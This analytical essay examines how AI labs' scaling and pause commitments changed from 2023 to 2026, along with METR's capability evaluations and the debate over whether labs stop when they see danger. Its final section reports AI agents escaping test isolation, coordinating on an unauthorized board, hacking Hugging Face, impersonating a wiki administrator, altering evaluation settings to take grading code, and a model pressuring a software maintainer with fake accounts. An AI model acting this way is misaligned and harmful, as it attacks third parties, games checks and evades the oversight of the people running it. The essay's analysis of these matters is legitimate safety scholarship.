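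Effective compute is hard to measure too. Anthropic suggested tracking it through metrics such as loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra and Denain (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A developer that tests after a set amount of growth in effective compute can test more often, but it has less time for each round.

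Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss also doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they learn to solve science problems and write code. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs use loss and other measurements to set common limits, which they would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. The tests Anthropic runs every three months could catch some of the improvement that loss misses.

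Safety margins are most useful when a model gradually improves at the tested skills, as it might when helping novices with biology. A bigger margin doesn't help much if the dangerous ability appears without its precursors, or if the model is sandbagging. A test after training might also come too late. Barnett and Thiergart warn that people could lose control of a powerful, misaligned model during training or while using it inside the company. Anthropic's plan to run some tests during training partly addressed this problem.

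More sensitive tests also produce more false alarms. Barnett and Thiergart worried that a company under commercial pressure would respond to an alarm with a quick, incomplete fix, or argue that the tests were too immature to justify stopping. Anthropic's policy let the company replace a test that proved too cautious, but only after pausing, confirming that the model was not close to the danger level and updating the policy. The policy needed some rule like this, but the rule also gave a company that wanted to continue a reason to argue that a test was too cautious.

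### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

METR's own difficulties show how quickly a good test can become too easy. When METR updated its task set in January 2026, it had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that needed eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

The next big jump came within weeks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. But METR had almost no tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is five and a half times the central estimate, so on the rough conversion used above, measurement error alone could use up nearly all of a sixfold margin.

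METR has since added harder tasks. By November, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In 2023, Anthropic chose tasks meant to take an expert two to eight hours as early warnings of dangerous autonomy. Tasks of that length no longer distinguish leading models well.

The speed of progress is easier to measure than the ability of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Under a scaling policy, a developer needs to know whether a particular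 model has crossed a threshold, and a reliable trend can't settle that.

Some of the abilities that matter most for automated AI research are also hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The weak results are mildly reassuring, but like any failed test, they don't establish an upper bound on what the models can do.

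Painter wanted more outside review of companies' tests and of the conclusions they drew. He thought a company could easily blur the difference between exploring what a model can do and showing what it can't. But outside reviewers can't always publish what persuaded them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but other experts could not fully check the reasoning behind them.

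### Why MIRI still wants the tests

MIRI does not want developers to stop testing. Soares had said that evaluations were harmless at worst and might show sooner that a shutdown was needed. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run the tests even if they can't justify the assumptions, provided they don't use the results to argue that a model is safe. They are more worried than Soares was about a false sense of security. A test can do harm if a company finds nothing dangerous and treats that as permission to build a stronger model.

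They admit that they have no other adequate way to show that a model is safe. For now, they recommend giving outside auditors the same access to models as the developer has, including versions without safety training. They also want labs to protect the weights against theft by insiders and the models themselves, and to monitor continuously for signs of misalignment. If a test comes back positive, they want development to stop until the company has a more principled argument for safety. They think a positive result can show "the latest point at which action must be taken", but that waiting for one may be dangerous.

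## How the labs' pause commitments changed between 2023 and 2026

In its first scaling policy, Anthropic promised something close to the stop that Barnett and Thiergart want after a positive test. It added a large exception in October 2024 and dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, so the policy texts can now be compared with a real case.

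### The texts side by side

Suppose that Juniper, the imaginary model, can automate most of its developer's research. The developer can't yet protect the weights from a hostile state, and a rival with weaker safeguards is three months behind. Whether the developer has to stop depends on which of these policies it follows.

| Policy | On stopping | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (19 September 2023) | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | Danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one; looser rules only in an "extreme emergency" |
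| Anthropic, version 2.0 (15 October 2024) | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (14 May 2025) | The same commitment | The same exception |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (24 February 2026) | No general promise; of its advice to the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Promises to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
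| Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | As in 3.0, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | With a clear lead, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards before release at the High threshold, and during development at Critical | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, adds little to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |

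Under version 1.0, Juniper's developer would have had to stop until its security was good enough. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of its measure of risk to avoid a race to the bottom. It allowed an exception for cases such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but even then it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

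Version 2.0 extended the exception to ordinary competitors, under conditions that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a rival's disregard for safeguards put the world at serious risk, Anthropic could reason that its own model added little danger and carry on. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

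OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Before using it, the company would have to confirm that a rival had actually gone ahead without comparable safeguards, so the exception might not apply if the rival were still three months behind.

Under versions 3.0 and 3.4, Juniper's developer can continue without invoking an exception. It has to publish an account of the risk, and it needs approval from its board and oversight trust if its case depends heavily on the rival.

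Anthropic also made smaller changes, which it lists in its changelog. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin. It also stopped treating its test of self-replication, the most measurable trigger in the first version, as a reason to require ASL-3 protection. If a model passed the test, Anthropic would only do more testing and speed up its preparation. In return, the company required an affirmative case that a model was well short of each threshold, which put slightly more of the burden of proof on the developer.

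In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, a promise that a commenter on Soares's review had already considered too weak. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. It said, for example, that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around its restrictions. But most of these changes left the company with fewer fixed obligations, and it made all of them before the rewrite.

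### What version 3.0 removed and added

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two lists differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models reach the automated research threshold make a strong argument that even a powerful state can't use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover misuse by employees, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals.

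Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is less demanding. The company will carry out ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems. It will also assess its models' alignment, improve its red-teaming and publish what it finds. It can usually go ahead even if these measures don't amount to a strong argument for safety.

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations. If it has a model past the research threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It will also try to match any single safeguard that a competitor does better at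 similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

Neither promise covers the case where a close competitor has worse safeguards, which is Juniper's situation. Mowshowitz points out this omission in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and considers the omitted case the most likely one. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

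The main additions are public documents. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It has to say when it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding goals, and publicly grades its progress on them. The goals in the first roadmap included world-class red-teaming by January 2027 and better security across the company by July 2027.

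According to GovAI, Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. It did remove a lower research threshold, which a model would have crossed by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model crossed it, the old policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic had removed its arrangements for staying able to pause. In 2023, Gray had singled out the company's promise to manage its finances to allow for a pause as a sign of real commitment.

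### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the world could be less safe if it alone paused, because less careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training. He didn't think it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and he denied that the change was a U-turn. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

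In its announcement, Anthropic gave two further reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

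The other problem was that the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, described protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

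Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite and defended it in his own name. He said getting one company to stop alone had never been a main goal of the policies. He had wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He thought they had succeeded in making companies work harder when the target was difficult but achievable, as with the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. But the targets for the next level were so far out of reach that staff either considered desperate long shots or hoped they wouldn't need to meet the targets soon.

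Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that a promise to stop can make a company less willing to recognize the danger that would require it to stop. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed one, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements. This is a good argument against letting a company enforce its own threshold, and MIRI could use it just as well as Karnofsky.

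Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm anyone. With the evidence ambiguous, he expected Anthropic to look deluded and its competitors to find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He did not rule out a future pause, but he did not trust anyone to specify the right conditions in advance.

The argument about competitors assumes that Anthropic cannot influence their behaviour or the government's. I.M.J. McInnis, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that political will depends partly on what the labs tell the public. McInnis wrote that if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon measures that would help humanity survive, its leaders should have said so as loudly as possible and called for a general pause. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless competitors overtook it, had "not yet arisen".

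### Two views of the exchange

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first viewed the new policy rather negatively. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable in return.

Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and the exception in version 2.0 had made every commitment conditional. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own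 progress and decides what to redact. They thought it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They also thought its efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument required.

Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but he was much less impressed with what replaced it. He wrote that the most important thing missing was a gate that a model has to pass before release. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument in certain cases, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. He thought the policy now amounted to trusting the company's leaders, and he saw little sign that they appreciated how hard the coming problems would be.

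Their main disagreement is over how much a public report can achieve without a rule attached to it. The first report gave some evidence for both sides. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey on model use, which Anthropic had partly relied on, was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Outsiders could hardly have made these criticisms if Anthropic had published nothing. But Anthropic did not have to change course in response, and by November the possibility it had overlooked was the main issue.

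### Whether Anthropic misled people

Mowshowitz quotes several people who accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Bensinger wrote, in a wider criticism of the labs, that he increasingly saw people at Anthropic and OpenAI as prone to rationalizing "promise-breaking and deception". Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy.

In Anthropic's defence, it wrote in the first version that it would update the policy periodically, with the approval of its board and after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky cites this right to revise the policy and says he always expected major changes to what he regarded as a first attempt. He also says Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That fairly describes version 2.0 but overstates the exception in version 1.0,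 which was much narrower. In version 1.0 Anthropic also said it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test, so a careful reader probably wouldn't have expected it to change its promise to pause.

Anthropic and its employees made more damaging statements about the policy in 2023 and 2024. In its response to the British government, Anthropic described the policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting" and did not make the promise depend on what competitors did. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. According to Habryka, some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

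Habryka also cites Hubinger, who once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Hubinger replies that he was explaining what the policy's conditions were and never said they wouldn't change. His original comment reads more naturally as a defence of a firm commitment, but even Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who was otherwise fairly critical of the company, thought Habryka had picked a bad example.

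Thomas's own account matters more, because he had less reason to exaggerate. He wrote that much of the first version of the policy, and many employees' statements about it, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thought sensible. He said this showed poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. Habryka does not blame Karnofsky for this, since Karnofsky had always described the policy to him as a weaker commitment.

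People also relied on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped score the labs' policies in 2023, said Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment and expected that some employees had used it against critics. He disputed the claim about voluntary commitments, because he thought the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

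The timing is also awkward for Anthropic. Thomas says staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in March and May of that year with the "public commitment" still in the opening sentence. The board approved the change only shortly before February 2026, so this doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to withdraw the promise. But people outside the company could not have known that its best-known safety commitment was under review.

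There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic misled people about how firmly it had bound itself, but much less that it intended to deceive them. Thomas says that no secret version of the policy gave the commitments a different meaning, and that people at the company understood them in different ways. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he argues that a company should still face consequences for breaking a promise, even a foolish one.

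### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice after February 2026. In version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one. By July the main test was whether the company observed or expected progress at double the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic also excluded cases in which AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. That change made the threshold harder to reach.

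Anthropic's second Risk Report came out in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". One of its main indicators was 1.97. METR responded on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

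On the same day, METR published its broader assessment of research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

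That range is very wide for a threshold set at exactly two. In Anthropic's example, progress at twice the normal rate means effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. It would grow about 17-fold at 1.3 times the normal rate and 729-fold at three times. METR measured abilities, not effective compute, so these figures only illustrate the scale. But they show how hard it is to tell which side of the threshold a company is on, even with access to its private data. METR wrote that it and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

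Anthropic had said earlier that week, in a filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

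Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold has three main consequences:

- **Outside review.** If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and omits important evidence, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic has to ask the reviewer for public comments within 30 days.
- **Safeguards.** Anthropic's own plan for the threshold applies, including the security research and the searchable logs.
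- **Delay.** Anthropic must stop if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument for safety, or if all its rivals at that level have better protections.

It is unclear how much of this took effect immediately. Because the finding rested partly on future models, Anthropic could argue that no existing model had crossed the threshold and that it did not yet have to arrange an outside review. The duty to delay also covers models Anthropic will develop imminently, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic could hardly be sure of that, since OpenAI was also reporting rapid progress.

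By then METR had done much of what an outside reviewer would do, although the policy did not yet require it. Anthropic's November pause in general releases also went beyond what the policy clearly required. But the pause does little about the main danger at this threshold, which comes from models doing research inside the company.

Some of the safeguards were also not due yet. In its first roadmap, Anthropic expected that automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027, and that it would have achieved most of its goals by then. The acceleration threshold came a little sooner. Under the roadmap, the improved red-teaming and much of the work on the logs were due in January 2027, and the broader security improvements in July 2027. The first version of the policy would have required a pause if dangerous abilities arrived before the safeguards.

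The announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's view. Anthropic declared that it had met a serious threshold, which he thought would have been much harder if doing so had forced it to stop. But the company was still tempted to sound reassuring. In August, when no pause was at stake, it gave the public a more confident answer than it had written down in private.

### How MIRI's 2023 doubts look now

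Soares complained in 2023 that even the most conscientious lab gave only vague conditions for stopping. Habryka predicted that no discovery about a model would force Anthropic to stop for long. Both look right so far, and Anthropic has since dropped even the reasonably clear part of its promise. A prediction market Habryka set up on whether Anthropic's policy would ever force a pause stood at about 0% by April 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

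Yudkowsky says more broadly that whenever AI companies promise to do something expensive for safety later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due", and he can recall only one exception. This is too sweeping as a description of Anthropic, which built and activated the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised and has kept them in place. By its own account, though, it could do so at a reasonable cost. The record fits a narrower claim, that Anthropic has kept the promises it could meet at a reasonable cost and rewritten those that might have made it fall behind its competitors.

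That record doesn't show whether a firm promise would have worked if governments had supported it. Hubinger and Christiano had said from the beginning that voluntary policies needed laws to back them, and the laws that followed mostly required paperwork. Hubinger now says people should put less weight on the original theory. A supporter of scaling policies can reasonably conclude that governments didn't pass the laws the plan needed. Critics at MIRI can answer that this was foreseeable, because the plan relied on companies to go first.

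No one has yet seen a lab choose between keeping a binding promise to pause and keeping up with its competitors when it had a model it considered catastrophically dangerous, because Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened. Labs can also pause training without having promised to, as some did in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz has said that he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and the pause significantly hurts the company.

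## Incidents, training pauses and calls for a slowdown in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February, it argued that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. Within about six months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training anyway, after their AI agents attacked real targets during tests.

### Anthropic's offer in June

Anthropic's most important statement before the incidents was *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* dates to 4 June. In it, Marina Favaro and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems. They also described an experiment on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best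 possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Favaro and Clark thought AI systems might build their own successors before most institutions were ready. They were especially unsure how this would affect alignment. The models might find solutions that people had missed, or the occasional misbehaviour of current models might become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

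Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expected Anthropic to stop if the other leading developers did too and developers could verify that the others had really stopped. This would require several labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Favaro and Clark noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. One lab could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front.

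Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, disputed this in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It was right about the text, because Anthropic wanted the option to pause but did not ask anyone to use it. When CNN asked Clark whether the industry should slow down or pause, he began by saying that Anthropic was going to keep building.

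OpenAI soon published a similar post by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. They wanted an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, but also repeated their goal of building an automated AI researcher. ControlAI predicted that the companies might argue less in public against a pause but would change little of what they did.

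### Two incidents in July

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), describes a further episode on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

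OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, which, like METR, traced the attack to how the test was scored. Redwood said the agents were seeking higher scores rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

OpenAI's agents had already escaped before July. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how they took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on their tasks, and in late May began impersonating one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. Yet *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the July attack caught its officials unaware. If OpenAI did know about the wiki by July, it didn't make good enough use of the warning.

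The other incident happened during a hacking test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so the test is a poor guide to how the model behaves for ordinary customers.

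Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed two tendencies. Mythos 5 believed from the start that it was in a simulation, and continued to believe this after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. It was also willing to do harm to complete its task. To test whether the mistaken belief fully explained the behavior, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful.

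The replay makes an honest mistake a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that had ignored other evidence might not have believed this message either. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Moody dislikes the word "rogue" for such agents because he thinks it makes them sound human and obscures other issues. One of those issues is surely that, in both cases, the people running the tests had set AI agents to work on hacking and failed to keep them away from real targets. California made a similar complaint when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

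### What the companies paused

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the pause lasted two weeks, while the company tightened and tested its research systems. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but continued with smaller runs and evaluations. It attributed these measures to the attack on Hugging Face and to tests suggesting that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

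About two weeks later, Anthropic said that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It was responding to the British test and to another incident reported in late July. *AISN #79* reported that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments that summer and hacked into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Each company made its own decision to pause, and Anthropic's written policy almost certainly didn't require a pause. Its firm promises to delay applied only at the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached that threshold.

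OpenAI's case is less clear. Its Preparedness Framework does not make an escape during a test a reason to stop training. But the framework would have required OpenAI to hold back development until the safeguards were ready if it had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had found only signs that Astra might have reached that threshold, so it may have been following the policy early or simply being careful.

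It is also unclear what either company had to do before it could resume training. Nolan compares the two pauses and lists several new safeguards, but mentions no test that either company had to pass first. OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

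These measures should make another escape less likely, but they don't remove the tendency that made the agents dangerous. Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks they train models on, because a model can learn from them that cheating is rewarded. To fix that, developers would have to change the training and then find out whether the change had worked on tasks they hadn't thought of.

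### Whether labs stop when they see danger

Defenders of the labs can reasonably cite the pauses as evidence in the labs' favour. Two rival companies interrupted valuable work without an order from a regulator, while each was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a trillion-dollar valuation. Anthropic paused even though it had said in June that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. ControlAI's prediction that the companies would change little was too pessimistic, at least for a few weeks.

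OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run is the best evidence for this view, because one of its reasons was a test result. Supporters of scaling policies had hoped for something close to this in 2023, when they wanted companies to detect a dangerous ability and stop before the ability caused harm. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra within a month of the announcement. Presumably the company had decided that the model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. *AISN #81* also describes concerns that Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

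Critics can answer that the companies stopped only after agents had attacked outsiders, and only for as long as they chose. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. Amodei, Clark, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, also credited the letter and hoped that next time companies would slow down before "any absurd loss of control events".

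The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a complete two-week stop would leave models handling tasks about 9% shorter than they would have without it, and a six-week stop about 23% shorter. Neither company stopped everything, so the real effect was probably smaller. A one-year stop would leave models handling tasks about a tenth as long.

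These two readings are largely compatible. The pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition prevents a lab from ever stopping. They provide little evidence about whether a lab would stop for a year, or for as long as it took to solve a problem nobody understood. They were also much shorter and less costly than the pause that would make Mowshowitz admit he was wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted predictable, industry-wide slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and serious preventive controls still seemed to him to be missing.

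### The calls in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, a much more direct call for a slowdown than his company had made in June. Three days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned over the risk of extinction. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies soon supported Amodei's call. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

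Amodei's first reason was that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If METR's trend held, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow roughly three- to tenfold in that time. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

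He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders, from METR for example, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
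- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic thus committed to more scrutiny, but not to any particular speed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Embedded evaluators with continuous access would still be better placed to notice gaps like the one in August, when METR had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report that was less reassuring than the public one. They could also report whether a company that said it had paused had done so.

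Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. In 2023, he wrote, models were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compared such research to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought present models provided plenty of useful evidence, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

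This is a fair argument against stopping research in 2023, but a weaker one against preparing to stop. Favaro and Clark had pointed out in June that countries took decades to build the trust and infrastructure behind earlier arms control agreements, and that the world doesn't have that long now. If verification takes years to develop, governments needed to start developing it before the models were dangerous enough to be worth studying.

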